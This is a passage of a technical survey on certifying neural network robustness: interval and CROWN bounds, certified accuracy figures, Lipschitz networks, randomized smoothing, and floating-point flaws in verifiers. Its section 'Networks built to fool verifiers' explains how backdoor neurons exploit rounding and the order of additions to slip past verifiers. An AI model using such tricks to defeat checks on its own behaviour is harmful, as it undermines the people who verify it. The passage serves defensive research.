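The network trained with the loosest bounds performed best. Yet Jovanović and colleagues prove that with a perfect optimiser, a strictly tighter relaxation could never do worse, because the tighter bounds certify any weights that the looser bounds certify on a given image. The tighter bounds must therefore have done worse because training failed to find good enough weights.

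Their explanation rests on two properties of the training loss, one of which is continuity. Interval bounds change continuously with the weights, but the original CROWN's bounds can jump. For an unstable ReLU, CROWN uses a lower line of slope 1 if the input's range extends further above zero than below it, and slope 0 otherwise. If the input z lies between −1 and u, CROWN bounds the output h by h ≥ 0 when u ≤ 1 and by h ≥ z when u > 1, so the lower limit on h drops from 0 to −1 as u passes 1. A tiny change in a weight can therefore make the loss jump, and the gradient gives no information about the loss beyond the jump.

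The other property is sensitivity, meaning how strongly the loss curves as the weights change. Zonotope bounds are continuous, but the loss computed from them is highly sensitive, so its gradient is reliable only for small changes to the weights.

The evidence for this account is good but partly correlational, because bounds that differ in one property usually differ in others. When Jovanović and colleagues modified existing relaxations to repair one property, they often damaged another. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) also supports the account by showing that smoothing the loss with random noise makes tight relaxations usable in training. But the best methods for ReLU networks in 2026 still use intervals, according to *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*.

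### What intervals can and cannot prove

Intervals are loose, and two theorems seem to conflict on whether they can be used to prove any good network robust.

Baader and colleagues proved an encouraging result in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2019). For any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any tolerance δ > 0, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds on every box of inputs in the region are within δ of the function's true range on that box. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) extended the result to a broad class of other activation functions, and *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) extended it to the rounded arithmetic that computers use.

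*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) gives a discouraging answer, using three points on a line. The points are at −2, 0 and 2, and are labelled negative, positive and negative. Each point has a region that reaches halfway to its neighbours, so the regions meet at −1 and 1. No ReLU network lets interval analysis prove the right label for every interval inside these regions.

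A correct classifier for the three points is easy to write down:

f(x) = 1 − |x| = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) is positive between −1 and 1 and negative outside. For x between −0.6 and 0.6, its true range is 0.4 to 1. Interval analysis puts each ReLU between 0 and 0.6 and subtracts both maxima, although they can't occur together. This gives a range of −0.2 to 1, so the analysis fails to prove that f is positive for these inputs, even though it is.

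The theorems don't conflict, because Baader's result always allows a tolerance δ. With δ = 0.01, a different network approximating the same function has interval bounds that prove the label for all x between −0.98 and 0.98. The function is at least 0.02 there, so the lower bound is at least 0.01. A smaller δ extends the interval closer to 1 but requires yet another network. No single network covers every interval short of 1, because the function falls to zero as x approaches 1 and eventually becomes smaller than any fixed tolerance.

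Mirman and colleagues prove a stronger limit for networks with a single hidden layer, which applies even when there is a gap between the regions. If points with alternating labels are two units apart, no such network can be proved robust at radius α around ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more of them. For α = 0.5, that means nine or more points. This limit is also compatible with Baader's theorem, which allows more layers, and they note that two hidden layers are enough for the positive result.

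They present their theorems as an explanation for the low certified accuracies seen in practice. That seems doubtful for the three-point result, because it depends on regions that touch, while certified training on CIFAR-10 uses regions of a few grey levels around photographs that usually differ far more. The positive theorem is also limited in practice, because it doesn't guarantee that the network is small or that training can find it.

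### Certified accuracy in 2026

The VNN-COMP 2026 report describes six networks trained with MTL-IBP, which their designers contributed as a source of hard verification problems. Each has seven layers, and the "wide" versions have more units per layer. α,β-CROWN checked 10,000 test images per network with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. Ladner and colleagues report these results:

| Images and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
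|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

Mirman and colleagues put the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2021 at 60.5%, when ordinary classifiers already exceeded 95% standard accuracy. The best certified network at ε = 2/255 has a standard accuracy more than 11 percentage points below that of ordinary classifiers, and its guarantee covers two thirds of the test images. The best at 8/255 is about 38 points below, and its guarantee covers about a third.

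Of the 60,000 verification tasks, 2,994 timed out, which took about 830 hours of running time. The timeouts also make it unclear which network is more robust at 2/255. The wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but its true robust accuracy would be 74.61% if every undecided image were robust, while the normal network's can't exceed 72.62%.

Some other results are stronger. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* used an automated search over training settings, such as λ, the learning rate and the speed at which ε rises, to reach 30.67% certified and 39.75% standard accuracy on TinyImageNet with MTL-IBP. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, AD-CERT reached 35.84% certified accuracy, slightly above the competition network, but its standard accuracy was lower, at 53.69%. CC-DIST, a related teacher-based method from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust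 Teachers* (2026), tends to keep more standard accuracy, with 43.78% standard and 27.88% certified accuracy on TinyImageNet.

The automated search also showed that earlier comparisons had often compared well-tuned new methods with poorly tuned old ones. CROWN-IBP, introduced in 2020 with 53.97% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, reached 59.86% after the search and gained more than five points of standard accuracy. At 8/255, plain IBP reached 35.35%, nearly matching the newer methods, so interval training has made almost no recent progress on CIFAR-10 at that radius.

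Published figures are probably somewhat too high because researchers commonly choose training settings by their results on the test images. The automated search did the same so that its figures would be comparable. When its designers repeated the search on CIFAR-10 with separate validation images, the results on the test images were almost always worse. They also found that cutting the time limit for verification from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image reduced the total for one set of MTL-IBP networks from 1,311 to 208 hours without changing which trade-offs came out best.

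### Limiting how fast outputs can change

A different approach limits the network's response to any change in its input. A function f has Lipschitz constant L if

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖₂ for all x and x′,

so the outputs can move at most L times as far as the inputs. A known L turns a margin m directly into a certified radius. Let d = f(x′) − f(x) be the change in the scores. The difference between two entries of d is at most √2 times its length, with equality when the two are opposite and the rest are zero. For any wrong label j,

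|dₜ − dⱼ| ≤ √2 · ‖d‖₂ ≤ √2 · L · ‖x′ − x‖₂,

so the margin stays positive whenever ‖x′ − x‖₂ < m/(√2 · L).

With L = 1, the margin of 0.3 between "dog" and "zebra" certifies an ℓ2 radius of about 0.21. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives a version of the theorem for other distances. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that once L is known, a certificate requires only one ordinary run of the network. The computation uses no relaxations or splits and cannot time out.

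L is hard to keep small. A network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, so ten layers with a constant of 3 each give a bound of 59,049, which is too large to be useful. Designers therefore build networks from layers with a constant of 1. Orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length, are a common choice because they also keep the signal from shrinking.

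*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) applied this design to networks with one to two billion parameters, about ten times as many as VGG-16. The networks keep their matrices exactly orthogonal during training and shift parts of the image sideways instead of using convolutions. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they improved certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1 by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks.

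That radius is small. A typical ImageNet input has 150,528 values, so an ℓ2 change of 1 spread evenly over them alters each by about 0.0026 on a scale of 0 to 1, which is less than one grey level. The same radius would also allow a single value to change from 0 to 1. LipNeXt's results therefore can't be ranked against the ℓ∞ results for MTL-IBP.

SortNet can be compared directly with ReLU networks because it limits how much its output can change relative to the ℓ∞ distance between inputs. In the figures that Melis and colleagues collected for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its certified accuracy is 40.39%, well ahead of every ReLU network, and its standard accuracy is 54.84%. It has no advantage at 2/255, where its certified accuracy is 56.94%, or on TinyImageNet, where it is 18.18%.

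### More data and larger models

Researchers hope to recover some of the lost accuracy with more training data, much of it produced by image generators. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) used 4 million generated images for CIFAR-10, 80 times the number of real training images, and mixed generated and real images at a ratio of three to one. For ImageNet it used 2 million generated images. Training on generated images can't make a certificate less valid, because the certificate depends only on the final weights and the input.

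Larger models have given mixed results. In the competition's table, widening the networks raised certified accuracy by half a point on TinyImageNet but lowered it on CIFAR-10, partly because more tasks timed out. Lipschitz networks avoid the timeouts, and Hu and colleagues see LipNeXt's results as evidence that these networks can benefit from being larger. But LipNeXt also has a new architecture and training procedure, so its gain over earlier Lipschitz networks may not come from size alone.

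## Randomized smoothing: guarantees for large image classifiers

Randomized smoothing puts no restrictions on the network, unlike Lipschitz networks, which can provide guarantees on ImageNet because their designers restrict every layer. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs an ordinary classifier on each copy and returns the most common answer. An attacker must change the original image more to overturn a larger majority, and a theorem converts the size of the majority into a certified ℓ2 radius.

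In 2019, randomized smoothing was the only certified defence that worked on full-size ImageNet photographs. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reports that no exact method had scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations, and that networks of that size needed special training that limited what they could learn.

### Origins in differential privacy

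The first guarantee of this kind came from research on privacy. A computation on a database is differentially private if it includes enough randomness that changing one person's record hardly changes the probability of any result. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) treated an image as the database and its pixels as the records.

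Their system, PixelDP, adds noise to the image or to the output of an early layer, then averages each label's score over many runs. Write Sₖ(x) for the average score of label k, a number between 0 and 1. Differential privacy supplies two constants, a and b, such that for any two images x and x′ within the chosen distance of each other,

Sₖ(x) ≤ e^a · Sₖ(x′) + b.

This limits how far the leading label's score can fall when x changes to x′. With x and x′ exchanged, it also limits how far a rival's score can rise. The leading label A therefore stays ahead if, for every other label j,

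S_A(x) > e^(2a) · Sⱼ(x) + (1 + e^a) · b.

With a = 0.5 and b close to zero, A needs more than 2.7 times the score of its nearest rival.

PixelDP worked on ImageNet, but it certified only 16% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, according to figures collected in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022). Its formula was also loose, so the classifier was always more robust than certified. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter removed this gap by calculating the worst case directly.

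### Deriving the certified radius

Let f be any classifier, called the base classifier. Let η be noise drawn independently for each pixel value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g is

g(x) = the label c for which the probability that f(x + η) = c is highest.

The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. With σ = 0.5 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, a typical η for an ImageNet photograph has an ℓ2 length of about 194, while the certified radii in these experiments are around 3 or less.

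Suppose f gives label A to at least a fraction p of the noisy copies of x, with p above ½, and an attacker then adds a change v to x. The proof must show that f still gives label A to more than half of the noisy copies of x + v. Because the proof uses no information about f except p, it must hold for the worst f consistent with p.

The points where f answers A must contain a share p of the noisy copies of x. In the worst case, they contain as few of the noisy copies of x + v as possible. To construct this case, start with the points where copies of x + v are rarest compared with copies of x, and add points in that order until the set contains the required share p. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, shows that no other choice is worse. For normal noise, the ratio of the two densities at a point z is

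exp( v·(z − x)/σ² − ‖v‖₂²/(2σ²) ).

This ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of v. The worst set is therefore a half-space, meaning all points on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to v.

The rest of the calculation takes place along a single line. Let Φ(u) be the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is at most u, and let Φ⁻¹ be the inverse function. To contain a share p of the noisy copies of x, the half-space must extend a distance σ·Φ⁻¹(p) beyond x. Adding v moves the centre of the noise towards the boundary, so A keeps a share of

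Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖v‖₂/σ ).

This is more than ½ exactly when ‖v‖₂ is less than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, then Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and R is about 0.64. If an attacker moves the image by 0.5, A still gets at least 61% of the votes. At a distance of 0.64, the guaranteed share falls to 50%.

The formula assumes all the other votes could go to one class. With a separate upper bound q on the runner-up's share, the radius becomes (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). In the example, q = 0.05 would raise R to 0.73.

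Cohen and colleagues also prove that p and q alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, because the worst-case classifier changes its label just beyond R. A particular classifier can be much more robust than its certificate. For example, suppose inputs lie on a line, σ = 1, and f assigns label B between −0.61 and 0.61 and label A everywhere else. At x = 0, about 54% of the noisy copies get label A, which gives a radius of 0.1. But the probability of B is highest at x = 0, where it is about 46%, so g returns A for every input and no perturbation can change its label.

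Smoothing can also damage a classifier, as in the example, where label B disappears. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) cites earlier work which found that smoothing shrinks decision regions and reduces accuracy more for some classes than for others.

*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) derives the same radius from a Lipschitz constant. If P(x) is the probability that a noisy copy of x gets label A, then Φ⁻¹(P(x)) changes by at most 1/σ times the distance that x moves. Smoothing thus gives any network the kind of bound on sensitivity that Lipschitz networks get from specially designed layers.

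### Estimating the vote from samples

Nobody can compute the exact vote shares of a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them. They first run the network on 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as their guess. They then draw 100,000 new copies and count the votes for that label. The copies have to be new because the label may have come first among the original 100 partly by luck. A binomial confidence bound on this count gives a number p that is below the true share with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ = 0.001 in their experiments. If p is above ½, the procedure returns the label and the radius σ·Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise it abstains.

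The number of copies limits the radius. Even if all n copies get the same label, the best available bound is p = δ^(1/n). For n = 100,000 and δ = 0.001, this is about 0.99993, and R is about 3.8σ. With σ = 0.25, no image can get a radius of 1, however good the base classifier is. Using 10,000 copies lowers the limit to 3.2σ, and a million raises it only to about 4.3σ. Much larger radii require a larger σ, which hides more of the image.

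### ImageNet results from 2019 to 2022

A network trained only on clean photographs does badly on very noisy ones, so Cohen and colleagues added noise to the photographs they used to train their base classifier, a standard 50-layer network called ResNet-50. They tested the smoothed classifier on 500 ImageNet photographs, with σ = 0.25 and 100,000 noisy copies of each photograph. Its standard accuracy was 67%, and its certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 49%.

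Salman, Yang and colleagues raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 to 56% with the same architecture by adding adversarial training. Their attack searches for a change to the image that lowers the correct label's average probability over several noisy copies, and the network then trains on noisy versions of the attacked image. Cohen's team had tried to raise the average error on individual copies, which made a weak attack. Ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier gave noticeably lower certified accuracy because it does not target the vote over noisy copies. As with certified training, a poor attack can't invalidate the certificates.

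The same work also reports results on CIFAR-10, where an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.435 around an image contains every ℓ∞ change of up to 2/255. At that ℓ∞ radius, the best smoothed classifier had 68.2% certified and 86.2% standard accuracy, both higher than for either MTL-IBP network in the 2026 competition table. The comparison somewhat favours smoothing, because its certificates are statistical and Salman and colleagues picked the best of all their models, some of which used extra training data.

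Noise-trained base classifiers are less accurate than ordinary ones. Denoised smoothing, introduced in 2020, avoids training a special classifier by putting a denoiser in front of a standard image classifier. The two together form the base classifier f, and the theorem still applies because it holds for any f. With the denoisers of 2020, however, certified accuracy on ImageNet was only 33% at a radius of 0.5.

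Carlini and colleagues replaced the denoiser with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator trained to recover pictures from noise. During its training, a picture x becomes

√a · x + √(1 − a) · noise,

where a falls from near 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. Dividing by √a gives x plus noise with variance (1 − a)/a, so they select the training step at which this equals σ². For example, a = 0.8 corresponds to σ = 0.5 on the model's pixel scale of −1 to 1, or 0.25 on a scale of 0 to 1.

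The method runs the denoiser only once per noisy copy. Image generation usually takes hundreds of small denoising steps and adds new noise at each, which produces sharper images but adds details that were not in the original. A single step gives a blurrier image that is more faithful to the original, and the classifier classifies it correctly more often.

Diffusion models also benefit from training on many noise levels. In a CIFAR-10 experiment at σ = 0.5, a classifier correctly labelled 60.1% of images denoised by a model trained only at that noise level, and 72.3% of images denoised by a model trained on the full range.

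For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues combined a 552-million-parameter diffusion model with a 305-million-parameter classifier, without retraining either. They tested 1,000 photographs, using 10,000 noisy copies of each. The table gives certified accuracy, with standard accuracy in brackets. The figures for Salman and colleagues come from Carlini and colleagues' paper.

| ℓ2 radius | Cohen and colleagues | Salman and colleagues | Carlini and colleagues |
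|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% (67%), σ = 0.25 | 56% (65%) | 71.1% (82.8%), σ = 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 29% (57%), σ = 0.5 | 37% (54%) | 38.1% (77.1%), σ = 0.5 |
| 2.0 | 19% (44%), σ = 1 | 27% (40%) | 29.5% (60.0%), σ = 1 |
| 3.0 | 12% (44%), σ = 1 | 20% (40%) | 13.1% (60.0%), σ = 1 |

At radius 0.5, the diffusion denoiser improved on the best earlier method by 14 percentage points. Some of that gain probably comes from the extra data used to pretrain the models. The extra data can't explain all of the gain, because on CIFAR-10 a classifier and denoiser that used no outside data also matched or beat most earlier methods at small radii after brief extra training on denoised images.

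The advantage disappears at larger radii. Carlini and colleagues claim to outperform specially trained models up to radius 2, but their own comparison includes an ensemble method from 2021 that scores higher, with certified accuracy of 39.8% at radius 1.5 and 30.4% at radius 2. At radius 3 that method reaches 23.4%, against their 13.1%. They suggest that the denoiser invents features of the wrong class when the noise is strong. Their smaller sample of noisy copies per image may also have contributed. With σ = 1 and δ = 0.001, certifying an image at radius 3 requires that at most three of 10,000 copies (0.03%) receive another label, whereas with 100,000 copies about 100 (0.1%) may.

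### Work in 2025 and 2026

*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier to cope with the distorted images produced when the diffusion model used as the denoiser misestimates the noise. On MNIST at radius 1.25, this raised certified accuracy from the previous best of 89.8% to 92.0%.

*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) tests strong noise (σ from 1 to 2) on 250 ImageNet photographs, using a classifier with 88.6% accuracy on clean images. It reports that extra denoising steps make the result more variable. Taking a vote among five denoised versions of each noisy copy reduced this variation and raised certified accuracy, but lowered accuracy on clean images. The extra votes help mainly on easy images, where they enlarge an already large majority and so increase the certified radius.

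*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) calculates how the noise spreads through a linear approximation of the network near the input. It reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with certification nearly ten times as fast. For ℓ1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes to all values, it reports 81.0% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 3, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method it compares against. These figures need caution because the theorem applies to the votes of the actual network, so a radius calculated from an approximation is guaranteed only if there is a bound on the approximation's error.

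### The chance of a false certificate

Each certificate has a probability of up to δ of being false, but this makes little difference to measured accuracy. Applying Cohen and colleagues' correction to a result of 49% on 500 images gives a lower limit of 48.0% with 99.9% confidence. That limit applies only to the 500 images tested. Sampling so few images adds a larger uncertainty, with a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points.

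With 100,000 copies, reducing δ from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the maximum radius only from 3.8σ to 3.6σ. However, the theorem assumes exact arithmetic, so using more copies can't remove errors from rounding.

### Using the smoothed classifier

The certificate applies only to the vote over noisy copies of the image. Running the base classifier once on the clean image carries no guarantee, so every prediction in live use also requires a vote.

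This vote can use far fewer copies than the one for certification. With 100 copies, Cohen's classifier took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet photograph and labelled 65% correctly. It abstained on 12%, because a small sample often leaves the winner uncertain. With 10,000 copies it abstained on only 1%.

An attacker can exploit these abstentions without leaving the certified region. Near the region's edge, the guaranteed share of votes for A is barely above half, so a small sample may not show a clear winner. Cohen and colleagues suggest addressing this by certifying a larger majority. In the example with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, guaranteeing A at least 60% of the votes everywhere in the region would reduce the radius from 0.64 to 0.51.

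Certification is slow. Each ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on one graphics card, or about 15 hours for the 500 test images at one noise level. Larger models take longer. Carlini and colleagues report 1.5 seconds per image for their denoiser and classifier together. If that applies to each noisy copy, certifying one image with 10,000 copies takes about four hours. But the running time is known in advance, whereas branch and bound may run out of time on an image that is robust.

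*Provable Robust Classification via Learned Smoothed Densities* (2020) argues that the amount of computation may not matter much because certification needs to happen only once, before deployment. This is a good argument if the goal is to measure a classifier's accuracy under attack, but it doesn't help a user who needs a certificate for a new photograph, because the certified radius depends on the votes for that photograph.

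### Limits on ℓ∞ robustness

Smoothing with Gaussian noise certifies an ℓ2 ball of radius R, and the largest ℓ∞ ball inside it has radius R/√d, where d is the number of input values. For a 224 × 224 colour photograph, √d is about 388, so an ℓ2 ball of radius 1 contains an ℓ∞ ball of radius only about 0.66/255. For CIFAR-10, where d = 3,072, the ℓ∞ radius is 4.6/255.

To guarantee robustness to changes of up to 2/255 per pixel on ImageNet, R must be about 3, and even the ensemble method certified only 23.4% of images at that radius. For changes of up to 8/255, R must be about 12.2. With 100,000 noisy copies, reaching that radius requires a σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the full range of a pixel.

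Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might suit other distances. Two results from 2020 show limits to this approach for ℓp distances with p above 2. The ℓp distance is the pth root of the sum of the pth powers of the changes, and it approaches the ℓ∞ distance as p grows.

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, consider any noise distribution that gives robustness for every possible base classifier. They prove that, for a fixed gap between the two highest scores, the average squared noise in 99% of the pixels must grow at least in proportion to d^(1 − 2/p) · ε². For ℓ∞ this is d · ε², so the noise per pixel must grow with √d. They conclude that the noise will eventually overwhelm the information in the image.

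In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) assume that each pixel's noise is drawn independently from the same distribution. For a broad class of such distributions, they prove that the largest certifiable ℓp radius shrinks with the input dimension d at least as fast as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p), which is 1/√d for ℓ∞. Gaussian noise already achieves this rate, so other noise in the class can improve the radius by at most a constant factor.

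*Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) says these results seem to make smoothing a "doomed method" for high-dimensional problems, then analyses how it might overcome these limits. That conclusion is too strong, at least for images, because neighbouring pixels usually contain similar information.

Cohen and colleagues had already shown why this helps. Suppose a classifier works on small images with noise σ. It can be used on images with twice the width and height by first averaging each 2 × 2 block of pixels. Averaging four independent noise values halves their standard deviation, so the larger image can take noise of 2σ and still give the same votes. The certified ℓ2 radius doubles, but so does √d, so their ratio, the ℓ∞ radius, stays the same. The noise per pixel grows with √d, as Blum and colleagues require, but it doesn't destroy the content that the classifier uses.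 Higher resolution alone therefore doesn't have to weaken the ℓ∞ guarantee.

Certificates might also avoid the dimension bound by using more information about the base classifier than its vote shares under one kind of noise. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) notes that the bound holds only for certificates without this information. It describes double sampling, which collects votes under a second noise distribution, and methods that reduce the dimension of the input. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) reduces the dimension, deriving a certificate for the full image from smoothing in lower-dimensional spaces. That certificate is again for ℓ2 distance, so it does not remove the barrier for ℓ∞.

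## Wrong verdicts from neural network verifiers

A verifier can give a false verdict even when the theorem behind its method is correct. The theorems about interval bounds, CROWN and randomized smoothing assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round most results. The verifier's code can also contain bugs.

### Rounding and the order of additions

Computers usually store a network's values as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. A 64-bit number keeps about 16 decimal digits and a 32-bit number about 7. Just above 2⁵³, 64-bit numbers can represent only even integers, so 2⁵³ + 1 rounds back to 2⁵³. Working from left to right, a computer therefore finds that

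2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ = 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 = 1.

Precision matters in the same way. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 with 32-bit numbers and 1 with 64-bit numbers.

Each unit in a network adds up many products. The order of the additions depends on the software library, the processor and the batch size, and parallel hardware may change it between runs. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, therefore distinguish the theoretical network, which uses exact arithmetic, from the deployed network, whose rounding errors depend on the order of the additions. They call a verifier practically sound if its proofs hold for the deployed network.

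Careful verifiers already allow for their own rounding. They round every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so the interval always contains the exact result. It also contains the deployed result if the verifier uses the same precision and adds in the same order. Otherwise it may not, as this sum shows:

1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 2⁵³ − 2⁵³.

Every step is exact when the terms are added from left to right, so interval arithmetic returns the single value 4. If the deployed network starts the sum with 2⁵³, each 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0, which lies outside the verifier's interval.

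Szász and colleagues prove that this problem affects linear bounds and zonotopes as well as intervals. They also show that two simple remedies fail, since neither adding the numbers in decreasing order nor adding them in decreasing order of absolute value always gives the smallest possible result. They suspect that finding an order that gives the smallest result is NP-hard, which would make an efficient algorithm unlikely.

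### Networks built to fool verifiers

Two attacks from 2021 had already exploited numerical errors. According to Szász and colleagues, Jia and Rinard's attack works only if the verifier and the deployed network use different precision. The attack by Zombori and colleagues causes errors inside the optimisation solvers that some verifiers call, so it does not affect verifiers that use only bound propagation.

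Zombori's team also showed how to insert a backdoor, a few extra neurons that change the network's answers when triggered. Szász and colleagues reused this technique with a new trigger, a "detector" neuron that computes a sum like the one above. The neuron's output depends on the precision or the order of additions, so the backdoor responds to the computer that runs the network, not to the input image.

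They added such backdoors to an MNIST network that its designers had trained to be robust at ε = 0.1. With the backdoor inactive, the network classified 98.11% of the test images correctly. With the backdoor active, it classified 0.11% correctly. Two versions of the network reacted to precision. Three others reacted to the order of additions, using these sums:

- Order1 adds 135 numbers whose exact sum is 15 but whose left-to-right sum is 0. Interval arithmetic in that order gives a range that includes every possible result.
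- Order2 adds 512 copies of 1/256, then 2⁵³ and −2⁵³. The left-to-right sum is 2, but the result can be 0 if 2⁵³ comes early.
- Order3 does the same with 512 copies of 1. Very few orders give 0, so a verifier is unlikely to hit on one by chance.

The team ran the three order-sensitive networks under all eight combinations of two software libraries, two kinds of processor and two batch sizes. Changing only the batch size could activate the backdoor. With the PyTorch library on a graphics processor, the Order1 network classified 98.11% of images correctly when it processed them in batches of ten and 0.11% when it processed them one at a time.

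Eight verifiers, including β-CROWN and DeepPoly, were then tested on the networks in ten configurations, with 100 MNIST images each. A configuration passed only if it certified none of the images.

| Backdoor | Environments that activated it | Configurations fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | those with the targeted precision | 10 of 10 |
| Order1 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order2 | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
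| Order3 | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

DeepPoly, the zonotope verifier DeepZ and an extension of each passed the Order2 test. Szász and colleagues attribute this to luck, because these tools may compute wider intervals or add in a different order.

These results matter most to someone who verifies a network from an untrusted supplier. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce a neuron that adds and subtracts 2⁵³, and a proof with a comfortable margin should hold despite ordinary rounding. This is not guaranteed, however, and Szász and colleagues cite work in which reordering the additions was enough to create adversarial inputs for a network.

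### Making proofs cover the deployed network

Numerical analysis provides a bound that holds for every order of addition. If each addition has a relative rounding error of at most u, the computed sum of n numbers differs from the exact sum by at most

(n − 1) · u · (|a₁| + … + |aₙ|).

For the Order3 detector, with u = 2⁻⁵³, this is about 1,026. The verifier would have to allow for any result between −514 and 1,538. Because this range includes 0, the verifier would detect the backdoor.

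The bound is loose for ordinary networks, especially at 32 bits, where u = 2⁻²⁴. A unit with 3,072 inputs between 0 and 1 and weights of size 0.05 would need an allowance of about 0.03 for rounding error, and later layers could magnify it. Many proofs have too little margin for that. The formula also assumes that the software computes a plain sum, but some fast convolution methods restructure the calculation.

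Szász and colleagues do not propose a practically sound verifier, but they expect one to need strong assumptions about the deployment environment, such as a fixed order of additions, to keep the computation manageable. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers with a set number of digits after the point and makes rounding errors easier to bound.

Another option is to verify the program that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* does this for networks written in C. It tests eight general-purpose software verifiers on a benchmark of 912 problems, which range from single activation functions to complete networks. The largest networks have about 170,000 parameters, roughly a thousandth as many as VGG-16.

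PyRAT, a leading neural network verifier, is also advertised as protecting against rounding errors. According to Kaulen and colleagues, its developers said in 2025 that it maintained "floating-point soundness". The developers' 2026 description limits this claim to runs on CPUs, and PyRAT competed that year on a machine with a GPU. Szász and colleagues did not test PyRAT.

### Rounding in randomized smoothing

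The smoothing theorem assumes noise that can take any real value, but a computer's random number generator has only finitely many outputs. This mismatch can invalidate a certificate. As an exaggerated example, suppose the input is a single pixel and the generator rounds its noise to multiples of 0.01. Adding noise to a pixel with value 0 always gives a multiple of 0.01, while adding it to a pixel with value 0.005 never does.

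Suppose the base classifier labels multiples of 0.01 as A and everything else as B, and the sampled noise contains only multiples of 0.01. When the pixel is at 0, all 100,000 noisy copies get label A, so with σ = 0.5 the procedure certifies a radius of about 1.9. But moving the pixel by 0.005 changes every label to B.

Real generators use much finer steps, and a trained classifier is unlikely to depend on the last digits of a pixel. But the theorem is general because it covers every possible base classifier, and rounded noise breaks that guarantee. One fix is to put the pixels and the noise on the same grid and calculate the radius for that discrete noise. This suits images because their pixels normally take only 256 values.

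### Tests with known answers

Most benchmarks can't reveal a false proof of a difficult property because nobody knows whether the property holds. Ladner and colleagues describe two benchmarks in the 2026 competition that address this problem.

The α,β-CROWN team designed SoundnessBench, a set of properties with hidden counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find. If a verifier reports "proved" for one of these properties, the known counterexample shows that the verdict is wrong. The 2026 version has 60 instances on two small networks. SuperSimple, which uses a standard attack, found no counterexamples. PyRAT found 7, NeuralSAT 13, Vibecheck 39 and α,β-CROWN 45.

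Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester created the other benchmark, SAT ReLU, from logical formulas. Each formula consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and it is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to its variables makes every clause true. The benchmark contains 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas, with 2 to 100 variables each. Manino translated each formula into a ReLU network that has a counterexample exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

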